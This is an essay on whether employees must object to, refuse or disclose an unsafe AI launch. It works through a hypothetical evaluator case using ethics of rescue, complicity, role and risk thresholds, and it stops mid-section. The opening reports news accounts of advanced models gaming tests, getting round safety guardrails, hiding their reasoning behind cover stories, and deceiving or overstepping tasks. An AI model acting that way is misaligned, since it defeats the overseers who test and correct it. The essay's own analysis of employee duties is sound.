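# Do Employees Have a Duty to Stop an Unsafe Launch, and Where Does It End?

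## What can an employee do about a launch they think is unsafe?

People who work on a product often learn of its dangers before anyone outside the company does. What they should do about them is an old topic in business and engineering ethics, where most of the writing concerns whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses what they take to be serious wrongdoing or danger. But much of what an employee can do about an unsafe launch (the release of a product or system into use) happens earlier and more quietly, in meetings and memos. At each point the employee may have obligations to the people at risk, to colleagues and to the company, and one course of action will not always satisfy all three.

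On 24 November 2026, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. It reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models, one of which an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources had two main worries. First, developers train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the tests, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now hide some of that reasoning or produce a cover story. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers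 and employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Both companies replied. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

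Two dozen sources cannot establish how common the worry is among thousands of staff, and people who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than colleagues who don't. Still, neither spokesperson denied the disagreement in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, two months earlier, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Astra had done badly on tests of alignment, meaning roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it. As long as companies do make such decisions, their employees are among the few people who can contest them beforehand.

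A launch can be internal, since a company can deploy a model to its own staff alone. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) described one such model, which Anthropic was using heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. If only public releases counted as launches, an employee who feared Model 2 would have had nothing to object to. That would be strange, because unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some insiders now favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies for good, so the decision to deploy a model internally may become the most important one.

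### The options

Apart from carrying on in silence, an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe can do at least nine things. In order of how far they depart from ordinary work, the employee can:

1. Ask a question. "Who has tested this, and on what?" commits the asker to nothing, and the answer may turn out to be a good one.
2. Object, which means telling people inside the organisation who can change the decision that it is wrong, and why. Grumbling to a friend over lunch doesn't count.
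3. Object in writing. The content may be the same, but now there is a record with a name and a date on it.
4. Escalate, by taking the objection to a higher or more independent level of the same organisation, up to the board.
5. Refuse to take part. The employee keeps the job but won't sign the approval or run the release.
6. Resign.
7. Dissent in public, criticising the employer or its plans without revealing confidential information.
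8. Disclose non-public information to a regulator.
9. Disclose it to the press.

The last two are forms of external disclosure, as is giving such information to a legislator. Sabotage and deception are not on the list because they take the decision away from the people entitled to make it. The other options try to change those people's minds or inform someone with a claim to know. The early options are easiest for an employee who takes part in the discussion that decides the launch or has direct access to it. Other employees first have to find out who is deciding and when.

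A later option on the list may be less risky for the employee than an earlier one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows staff to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the company promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. Its promise to people who refuse to take part is narrower. It covers refusing to participate in misconduct, which OpenAI defines mainly as breaking the law, regulations or company policy, and a launch can be dangerous without breaking any of those. On paper, then, an OpenAI employee may be safer going to a regulator (option eight) than declining to help with the release (option five), though practice may differ.

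An employee can also combine these options. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and that two current employees then publicly backed some of what Coxon had said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and kept the job. Contracts once made this kind of criticism harder. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company) from future contracts after the clauses drew public attention in May 2024, and released most former employees from those they had signed. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

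The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler scheme in 1970. Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to improve it by complaining, which he called voice. Voice gives managers more information, since they learn only that something is wrong from a resignation letter that gives no reasons. Hirschman argued that loyal members are slower to leave and more willing to speak up. The last part fits workplaces poorly, because managers may mistake criticism for disloyalty, and then loyal employees keep quiet. On the list above, resigning is exit, refusing to take part is partial exit, and nearly everything else is voice, though some forms are much more forceful than others.

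### A case

Suppose a company plans to release an AI model in five days. One of the six evaluators who test the model for dangerous abilities finds that it gives usable help with an attack on hospital networks in 3 of 50 test runs. The safeguards team expects its filter to catch such requests, and the executive in charge wants to go ahead.

### May, must, and more than must

For each option on the list, the evaluator can ask whether they may take it, whether they must, or whether it would be more than anyone could demand of them. Moral philosophers long sorted acts into three classes: required, forbidden, and merely permitted (wrong neither to do nor to leave undone). In 1958 J. O. Urmson argued that these classes leave out acts like that of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act is splendid, but he would have done no wrong by staying where he was. Philosophers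 call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good to do but go beyond what duty requires.

The boundaries of this class are disputed. Holding a door open is also good to do and no great wrong to omit, but few people want to class it with the grenade example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), some definitions therefore require great sacrifice or risk, though philosophers disagree about whether every supererogatory act must involve sacrifice. If it must, only some of the nine options will qualify. Asking a question in a meeting usually causes a moment's awkwardness, and it would be odd to call that heroic. Giving up a career is a much better candidate. But sacrifice alone doesn't make an act supererogatory, because duties can require it too. For example, a person who owes a large debt has to pay it even if doing so causes hardship.

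Praise is an even less reliable guide to whether someone has done more than their duty. People admire whistleblowers, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, we often praise people for doing their duty when they had to overcome fear to do it. The evaluator's colleagues might admire the evaluator for objecting, even if they would have been right to blame the evaluator for keeping quiet.

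An old tradition denies that any good act goes beyond duty. Luther and Calvin held that nobody can do even all that God commands, let alone more, and that every good work is already owed. An employee who took a secular version of this view could no longer take comfort in thinking that speaking up would have been good but wasn't required. Most people want to be able to think that about some acts, but it is hard to say which of the nine options it applies to.

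Even if the evaluator has a duty to object, other duties may outweigh it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross listed five basic duties: to keep promises, to make good the wrongs one has done, to return services one has accepted, to do good in general, and not to harm others. He thought that none is absolute, but that each always counts for something, even when another outweighs it. He thought it permissible, for instance, to lie to a would-be murderer who asks where a friend is hiding.

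Ross called these prima facie duties but admitted that the phrase was unfortunate, since it suggests duties that may turn out to be illusions. A clearer name is pro tanto duty, meaning a duty with real weight that stronger reasons can outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross held that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to do good, and that keeping a promise generally does too, so only a substantial benefit can justify breaking one. Ross gave no formula for weighing duties, so people have to weigh them case by case.

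An employee has many duties of this kind. Most employees at a technology company have promised to keep its secrets, and many have reason to be grateful to it. They also stand in particular relations to their colleagues, and Ross insisted that such relations matter in themselves, so that other people are never merely possible beneficiaries of what we do. When a product turns out to be dangerous, these duties still weigh against whatever the employee owes to the people at risk. The claim that the evaluator has a pro tanto duty to object is therefore fairly modest. It means that silence would need a justification other than not wanting to object, but it leaves open which justifications would be sufficient.

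### Objecting and revealing

Whether an employee must object to a launch and whether they must reveal secrets about it are separate questions, though people call both "speaking up." Reasons that apply to one may not apply to the other. An employee who tells the executive in charge that a launch is wrong reveals nothing to outsiders and breaks no promise of confidentiality. The main reasons not to object are the time it takes, the chance of being mistaken, and the fear of annoying someone powerful. Disclosing information outside the company may also break a promise, expose colleagues who spoke freely, or give attackers useful information, such as how to get a model to help attack a hospital. So disclosure ordinarily needs a stronger case than objection does, whatever its exact conditions are.

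OpenAI's rules treat raising a safety concern inside the company differently from taking it outside. The company asks staff to raise concerns, preferably in the ordinary discussions around research and launches. If that fails, they can go to its compliance team, which can pass a concern up as far as a committee of the board. Staff are "always free" to go to a regulator or to Congress, but the company does not ask them to. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as an example of misconduct. A company has an obvious interest in setting these limits, and its policy cannot settle what morality requires. The law can also set different limits. In an appendix for staff in the European Union, OpenAI notes that the law there may protect even disclosure to the media in limited circumstances.

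In the invented case, the evaluator might have a duty to tell the executive that the launch should wait, and a duty not to give the test results to a newspaper. They might instead have a duty to inform both, or no duty to inform either. There could even be cases where an employee should go outside the company without first objecting internally, for example because the people in charge already know of the danger and are hiding it.

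Confusing the two questions can lead employees into either of two mistakes. An employee who is sure that silence would be wrong may go straight to a reporter when an email to the right person would have fulfilled the duty. Another may decide, perhaps correctly, that they shouldn't leak documents, and conclude that they can do nothing, even though seven of the nine options on the list reveal no secrets. The second mistake is probably more common, if only because it is more comfortable.

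## Why would an employee have a duty to object at all?

Harm, complicity and role are separate grounds for a duty to object, and they don't all apply to the same people. Most people would say that the evaluator should speak up because somebody could get hurt. That is a good reason, but it applies to anyone who knows of the danger, including a visitor who read about it on somebody's screen. Many would add that the evaluator owes more than a visitor does, either because the evaluator helps bring about the launch (complicity) or because finding dangers is the evaluator's job (role).

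Four people at the evaluator's company know about the test result. The evaluator ran the tests. An engineer who built the serving system, the software that will run the model for customers, read about the 3 bad runs in the notes from a launch meeting. A salesperson who has already promised the model to several customers overheard two evaluators discussing the result in the lift. A researcher on another project came across the test report in a shared folder and understood it better than most people would, because they once worked in network security. None of the four has said anything to the executive yet.

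### Preventing harm

The best-known argument for a duty to prevent harm comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which was about refugees in East Bengal, not companies. Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He also offered a weaker principle, which covers only very bad things and doesn't apply if preventing them means sacrificing anything morally significant. Even the weaker principle requires a passer-by to rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, since muddy clothes are not morally significant. T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from 1998, is more demanding than Singer's weaker principle but less demanding than his stronger one. Scanlon thought it wrong not to prevent something very bad if we could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. He also took past rescues into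 account, which limits the total sacrifice required of any one person.

These principles differ mainly in how much sacrifice they can require of the rescuer. All three require telling the executive about the test result when that takes only an email and some awkwardness. But suppose the executive tends to fire people who bring bad news. A job matters morally, if only because other people may live on the pay, so the duty lapses under Singer's weaker principle. The stronger one still requires telling the executive if patients' lives are at risk. Under Scanlon's principle, the duty depends on whether losing the job is a moderate sacrifice, which it may be for an AI researcher with four other offers and probably isn't for someone whose visa depends on the employer.

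Employees usually risk more by going outside the company than by objecting within it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator, and he and his family had to spend hundreds of thousands of dollars when the company's lawyers pursued them. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether risks like these put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010), in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, think a moral duty to prevent harm by whistleblowing may be defensible but that legislators can't feasibly turn it into law. Both worries are much less serious when the employee only has to write to a manager.

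Under Singer's principle, distance does not matter, so patients the evaluator will never meet count as much as a colleague at the next desk. The number of other people who could help does not matter either. This bears on the evaluator's duty because she or he is one of six, and each may expect another to raise the problem. If each is 90% likely to leave it to the others, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. Singer replies that nobody at the pond is less obliged to help because other people are doing nothing. He does allow that what others have already done matters. If a colleague has shown the executive the result, the evaluator no longer has to, though the colleague may still need support.

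The duty to rescue applies to all four employees, because they all know about the danger and can reach someone who could act on it. It would apply to the visitor too. But it doesn't cover looking for dangers, and it applies less clearly to a launch than to the pond, where the child will certainly drown without help. The evaluator has 3 bad runs out of 50 and a filter that may work. The duty is weaker when the harm is less likely, but sending the executive a message is such a small burden that even a modest chance of serious harm seems enough to require it.

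### Taking part

The engineer did not make the decision to launch, but the launch will run on the engineer's software. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the wrong, whatever difference their own part makes. On this view, which *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out and criticises, the engineer's part matters even if the company could have hired someone else to build the software. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog essay, describes his example of the Dresden firestorm, in which someone who took part in the bombing has a permanent moral connection to it that a person at home in Iowa lacks, even if the same number of people would have died anyway.

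Kutz expected employees to resist this conclusion. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe the company also uses them in making land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit just by continuing to work with the company, though the engineer may not care for its aims. Another example is Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory takes Defense Department money for technology likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she can't sustain her excuse psychologically.

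Pauer-Studer thinks that some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension about their work, and that a theory of complicity shouldn't excuse them for that. She proposes asking instead whether the harmless description of someone's job is coherent, given the rules and aims of their organisation. "I only build the serving system" does badly on this test when the system's whole purpose is to put the model in customers' hands.

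Other philosophers insist that complicity requires a causal link. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in a précis of their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise* that shares its title, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. By that definition, deliberately overlooking a wrong may not count as complicity if it changes nothing. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, disagrees, holding that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are to blame whether or not they contribute to it causally. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, argues that ordinary causal responsibility can account for the standard cases in criminal law, but he leaves some room for complicity as a separate idea.

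Lepora and Goodin also tried to say how much blame a contributor bears. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, another blog essay, presents it, their formula is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily, know that they are contributing and know that the result is wrong. Badness measures how bad the main wrong is. Contribution depends on things like how essential someone's part is, how close it comes to the harm and whether they can reverse it. Nobody at the company wants attackers to shut down a hospital, so shared purpose is zero, and each person's score is responsibility times badness times contribution. If the launch has a badness of 100, the evaluator who signs the approval knowing the result might have a responsibility of 1 and a contribution of 0.4, for a score of 40. The engineer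 might have 0.7 and 0.2, for a score of 14. The salesperson, who half understood a remark in a lift, might have 0.3 and 0.1, for a score of 3. The researcher contributes nothing and scores zero.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure such things. But multiplying them sensibly assigns no blame to someone who played a large part in a launch but couldn't have known what was wrong with it. People shouldn't be able to escape blame by deliberately avoiding finding out, so Lepora and Goodin also count those who should have known, at least in most cases.

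Complicity gives someone a reason to speak only if their silence is part of their contribution to the wrong. Otherwise, the obvious remedy is to stop contributing, which the engineer could do by quietly moving to another team. Lepora and Goodin allow that tacit assent can become complicit when it encourages the wrongdoer, as when criminals offend again because they know a witness won't report them. Similarly, if the executive goes ahead partly because none of the evaluators has complained, their silence has helped. The researcher's silence probably hasn't, because nobody was waiting to hear from the researcher. The philosopher Michael Davis, quoted in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, goes further and derives most whistleblowers' obligations from their complicity instead of from their power to prevent harm.

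Complicity also requires that somebody is doing wrong. An executive who has seen the result and still decides to put hospital networks at risk is doing wrong, but one who has never heard of it may be making an honest mistake, and then it is hard to say what the engineer would be complicit in. The duty to rescue doesn't have this difficulty, since the danger to patients is the same either way.

### Having the job

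A swimmer who sees a child in trouble at a pool has to do something, and a lifeguard also has to watch for trouble. Similarly, the evaluator's role includes a duty to look for danger, which goes beyond the duty to rescue.

In *Whistle-blowing, moral integrity, and organizational ethics* (2010), the business ethicist George Brenkert connected the duty to report with a person's position, which he called positional responsibility. On this view, people who know of a significant wrong because of their position, and who are well placed to report it, have a responsibility to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on business ethics, Brenkert derived the duty to blow the whistle from a duty to prevent wrongdoing, so his view has something in common with a duty to rescue. "Position" needn't mean a job title, since the salesperson was in a position to know just by taking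 the lift at the right time.

The evaluator's position is special because other people rely on it. The engineer doesn't test models for dangerous abilities because six evaluators do, and the executive may take their silence as a sign that the tests went well. A company whose evaluators keep quiet could be less safe than one with no evaluators, where everyone would know that the models hadn't been tested. The evaluator has also accepted a paid job that includes this duty, and so has little reason to complain that it is a burden.

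A company can define the job narrowly, though. If the evaluator's job description says only to run the tests and enter the scores in a database, an evaluator who has entered "3/50" has done everything it requires. Bocchiola and Ceva argue in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* that people who hold an office share a responsibility to examine their institution and correct its failures, and that oversight belongs primarily to the institution's own members. An evaluator who held office in this sense would still have to make sure that someone who could delay the launch understood the score.

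Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty. They see more room for a duty where reporting is an established institutional practice. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they describe such reporting as an ordinary practice of answerability that lets an organisation correct itself. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, argues that whistleblowing disclosures should remain a last resort. Few people on either side of this dispute about disclosure would call telling one's own manager a last resort.

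### Four employees

| | Rescue | Complicity | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Yes | Yes, especially if silence looks like approval | Yes, including a duty to look |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes, through the serving system | Only for faults in the serving system |
| Salesperson | Yes, but knows little | Slightly, and more after selling to a hospital | Only for what customers hear |
| Researcher | Yes, and understands the danger | No, unless the work goes into the model | No |

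The evaluator is the easy case because all three grounds imply that the evaluator should write to the executive, whichever of them is fundamental.

The salesperson and the researcher are harder cases. The salesperson contributes to the launch but can't judge the result. The researcher can judge it but has no part in the launch, so if complicity were the only ground for a duty to object, the researcher could close the report and go back to work, which seems wrong. Rescue explains better than complicity why a former security specialist who can see that a model may help someone attack hospitals has a good reason to tell the executive. It would be odd to dismiss that reason because the specialist doesn't work on the launch.

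A duty to rescue is a weaker explanation of why the evaluator should speak up first. If all that matters is who knows and who can help, the evaluator and the researcher are in much the same position. Some philosophers hold that when several people could perform a rescue, they are collectively responsible for it until a fair procedure assigns it. A division of labour at work is a rough procedure of this kind. The company assigned the task by hiring evaluators, so the researcher can reasonably begin by asking the evaluator whether the executive knows. If the executive doesn't know and the evaluator won't tell them, the researcher has to tell them.

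Complicity matters most for the engineer, and mostly after an objection has failed. Once the executive has heard the warning and chosen to go ahead, the duty to rescue may require little more of the engineer inside the company. But the engineer still has to decide whether to switch on the serving system.

### Objections

Several objections to this duty start from something true, but most of them are better arguments against blocking a launch than against speaking up about one. People who block a launch substitute their own judgement for everyone else's, so they need to be right about the whole balance of risks and benefits. Someone who reports a test result only needs to be right that the result matters and that the people deciding may not have understood it.

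Executives often know more than an evaluator can. This one may know how well the filter worked on earlier models, or what the company has promised to regulators. Max Weber held that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out a superior's order as if he agreed with it. *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) quotes Weber and describes a more common complaint, that officials who publish state secrets claim a superior say in matters that elected representatives should decide. The complaint has less force in a company, because the public never elected the executive. But the executive does have some authority over the launch, and an evaluator who reports the result, unlike one who sabotages the release, leaves that authority intact. Even Weber assumed that the civil servant would object first and obey only if the superior insisted. Executives know more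 than their staff partly because their staff tell them things, so an evaluator who keeps quiet out of respect for the executive's wider knowledge leaves the executive less well informed.

Another common thought, that someone else would do the work anyway, may not excuse an employee. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists it among the likely reasons AI companies press on despite the risks. He illustrates it with a 2019 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström answers that explaining someone's behaviour doesn't automatically excuse it. Kutz would add that people who take part in a wrong are accountable even if they were replaceable. Lepora and Goodin need a different answer because they care about causal contributions. They count contributions that might have been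 essential, even if they turned out not to be, such as that of a back-up assassin whose colleague shoots first.

Even so, refusing to do replaceable work may achieve very little. If the engineer won't run the release, a colleague can probably do it soon. The engineer's warning is harder to replace, because a successor will know how to run the software but may not have read the launch notes, and the company is unlikely to look for someone who shares the engineer's doubts. So a replaceable employee has less reason to think that quitting will help, and more reason to raise concerns before leaving.

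In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government, named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it. Thompson didn't conclude that nobody is responsible, but a company might reach that conclusion about the hospital launch. The evaluators reported their number, the safeguards team built a filter, and the executive trusted them both. Suppose the model gives usable help in 6% of runs and the filter catches 95% of dangerous requests. An attacker would then succeed in 0.3% of attempts, but one who can make 500 independent attempts would have nearly a four in five chance of succeeding at least once. Each team had done its own part, but perhaps nobody multiplied the two rates.

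In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan identify three things that can make a member of a group blameworthy for more of what the others contribute: shared intentions, influence on one another, and common knowledge. Common knowledge means roughly that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it too. Once someone objects in a meeting, the engineer can no longer honestly say that the filter was somebody else's business, and the executive can no longer honestly say that nobody mentioned a problem. When many people contribute to a launch, it is harder to blame any one of them for it, but it is also more important that somebody tells the others what they know.

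The benefits lost to a delay deserve more weight than people who worry about safety often give them. If the model would help overworked doctors spot tumours, a month's delay may harm patients, and nobody will ever learn which ones. Singer's stronger principle accounts for this, because failing to promote a comparable good is one of the sacrifices that can cancel the duty. Whether the launch is worth the risk depends on how large the benefits are. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development ends in human extinction, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers.

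Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 35 releases without one is slightly less than half. The evaluator is worried about hospitals rather than extinction, but smaller risks add up in the same way. An employee could accept all of this and still think the launch worthwhile. They would then have a weak case for blocking it, but they would still have an ordinary duty to pass on the result, because the executive can't weigh the doctors' benefits against a risk that nobody has reported.

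The remaining objection is that a rival will launch something worse. Häggström finds this belief in the history of the leading AI companies. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each company can use the argument against the others, but they can't all be the safest. Still, the argument is sometimes right. If the rival's model has no filter and customers will buy whichever comes first, launching on time could protect hospitals better than waiting. Lepora and Goodin would say that contributing to such a launch might be the right thing to do and still be wrong in itself. But a company that justifies launching quickly by claiming to be more careful than its rivals has a particular reason to want to hear about its own model's faults.

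Reporting also has drawbacks, which grow as more people do it. If everyone who had heard a rumour about the tests wrote to the executive, the executive might miss the evaluator's message among two hundred others, several of them garbled. The salesperson can avoid adding another message by asking the two evaluators from the lift whether they have told anyone who can delay the launch.

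## How sure must the employee be?

How sure the evaluator must be depends on what they plan to do and how much harm it would do if they are wrong. They don't know that the launch will hurt anyone. Three bad runs out of 50 are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%, and the filter may or may not work. An employee who waited for certainty would usually object too late, but if a faint suspicion were enough to justify any action, one nervous employee could publish a company's secrets because of a fluke.

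The philosopher Rudner (1953) made the same point about science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

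Some philosophers replied that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. On this view, an evaluator could simply enter "3/50" in the database. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. To get the evaluator's figure, somebody had to decide that three of the model's answers were "usable help" and that a fourth, vaguer answer wasn't. How strictly to mark such answers depends partly on what happens if the marker is too lenient.

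### Two thresholds

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of action matters. Let the harm be 1,000 units and let p be the probability that the launch causes it. Objecting to the executive costs 1 unit, mostly in time and awkwardness, and has a 0.2 chance of preventing the harm. Disclosing the test results outside the company costs 15 units, because it exposes colleagues and may help attackers, and has a 0.5 chance of preventing the harm. Then:

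- Objecting has an expected benefit of 0.2 × p × 1,000 = 200p, which exceeds its cost of 1 when p is above 0.5%.
- Disclosing has an expected benefit of 0.5 × p × 1,000 = 500p, which exceeds its cost of 15 when p is above 3%.

An evaluator who thinks the danger is 2% should therefore object but not disclose. Disclosure requires six times the probability that objecting does, even though it is more likely to work, mainly because the evaluator can withdraw an objection but can't take back a test report that a newspaper has published. If the evaluator objects and the filter turns out to be excellent, the evaluator can tell the executive the next morning, and the company will have lost only an afternoon.

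Passing the 3% threshold only means that disclosing is better than doing nothing. At 4%, the expected gain is 5 units from disclosing and 7 from objecting. The evaluator can also object first and disclose only if that fails. The expected gain is then (200p − 1) + 0.8 × (500p − 15), or 600p − 13, which is higher than the gain from disclosing straight away (500p − 15) whatever p is. This assumes that disclosure would work just as well later, which may be false if the launch is tomorrow or if the executive would use the warning to hide the results. A failed objection can also change p, because the executive may explain something about the filter that the evaluator didn't know, or may have no explanation.

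This arithmetic gives a promise of confidentiality no weight beyond the consequences of breaking it. Ross thought that promises matter in themselves, which would put the threshold for disclosure above 3%. The arithmetic also leaves out rights, which may lower the threshold. The hospital patients never agreed to the risk, and it isn't obvious that benefits to other people can make up for imposing it on them.

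A more serious problem appears when the harm is very large. If the harm is a million units instead of a thousand and everything else stays the same, the confidence needed to justify disclosure falls to 0.003%. Someone who feared that a launch might end humanity could then justify leaking almost anything on almost any suspicion. But nobody can tell by introspection whether their confidence is 0.003% or a tenth of that. So the greater the harm employees fear, the more reason they have to check their judgement against other people's.

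### When any one of several people can act

Suppose that disclosure would be a mistake, and that each employee who knows about the test has a probability e of wrongly thinking it justified and disclosing. If n employees know and decide independently, the chance that at least one discloses is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e at 5%, that is about 26% for the six evaluators, 40% for ten people and 64% for twenty. So if twenty people know the secret, it will probably get out even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

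Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each person's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the person with the highest estimate decides, and that person is usually the most mistaken. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't.

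The curse applies much more to disclosure than to objection, because an employee who objects leaves the decision to someone else. It also applies to vetoes: if the launch needed all six evaluators' signatures and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a safe launch about 26% of the time.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to launches. If five companies could each release a similar model, the company most optimistic about its safety will tend to release first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions often deal with the curse already. For example, a chemist can send a promising malaria drug on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to find them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.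 He also says large technology companies shouldn't rely on their own first judgement of an innovation. So an evaluator who distrusts their own alarm because of the curse should distrust the executive's confidence for the same reason.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. People can pool their evidence and reasoning, which the six evaluators can do without telling any outsider. They can adjust their own estimates to allow for the curse. Or they can, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to a group decision, such as a majority vote, while still believing the group is wrong.

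The adjustment can be large. Suppose a launch is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and six evaluators each judge correctly 75% of the time. If one is alarmed and the other five are not, the formula in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives the alarmed one a 1 in 82 chance of being right, or about 1.2%. But if the other five are reasoning in the same way, some of them may be alarmed too and keeping quiet because nobody else has acted. Their silence is then much weaker evidence that the launch is safe. The essay's mathematical solution is for each alarmed person to act with a set probability. For fifteen people who are each 75% reliable and would act on anything better than even odds, that probability is about 15%.

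Few people would want to roll dice before leaking a document, and a vote works better anyway. If the fifteen judged independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

### When silence is the mistake

These calculations assume that the evaluators judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. If the five calm evaluators all relied on the same reassuring memo from the safeguards team, their five opinions count as only one, and the alarmed evaluator's chance of being right goes from 1.2% back to 50%. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggests that a company may also hire people who already share its outlook. Even evaluators who never spoke to one another could then make the same error.

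*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies more broadly that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it may do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He would probably have lost an imagined vote among everyone with access to the documents. They suggest that a vote including outsiders might have gone differently, and that we may remember unilateral acts that went well more readily than those that went badly. But they concede that where people are already too reluctant to act alone, deferring to the group makes the bias worse.

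Experiments can partly answer which bias is stronger. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including doctors, elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often, because they didn't allow enough for what others might know. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and this held them back when few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Those conditions often apply to an unsafe launch, since only a handful of employees may have seen the results. The curse is probably weaker there than the formula implies, though the experiments used scenarios and economic games in which nobody risked their job.

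### Colleagues who disagree

Suppose the evaluator talks to a colleague who has seen the same evidence. The evaluator thinks the chance of serious harm is 4%, and the colleague thinks it is 1%. Philosophers call two such people epistemic peers, and they disagree about what epistemic peers should do next.

On the equal weight view, two people who are equally able to judge a question should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates this with David Christensen's case of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $45, and another gets $43. If they are equally good at arithmetic, and neither is unusually tired or drunk, both should become much less confident in their answers. Neither can conclude that the other is wrong just because their answers differ.

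Defenders of the steadfast view think it can be rational to keep one's opinion when others disagree. Peter van Inwagen argued that a person may have evidence or an insight they can't communicate. An evaluator who has spent three weeks with a model may well have a feel for it that they can't convey in a report. But as Richard Feldman pointed out, the other person may have private evidence too. The engineer who built the filter has probably spent just as long working with it.

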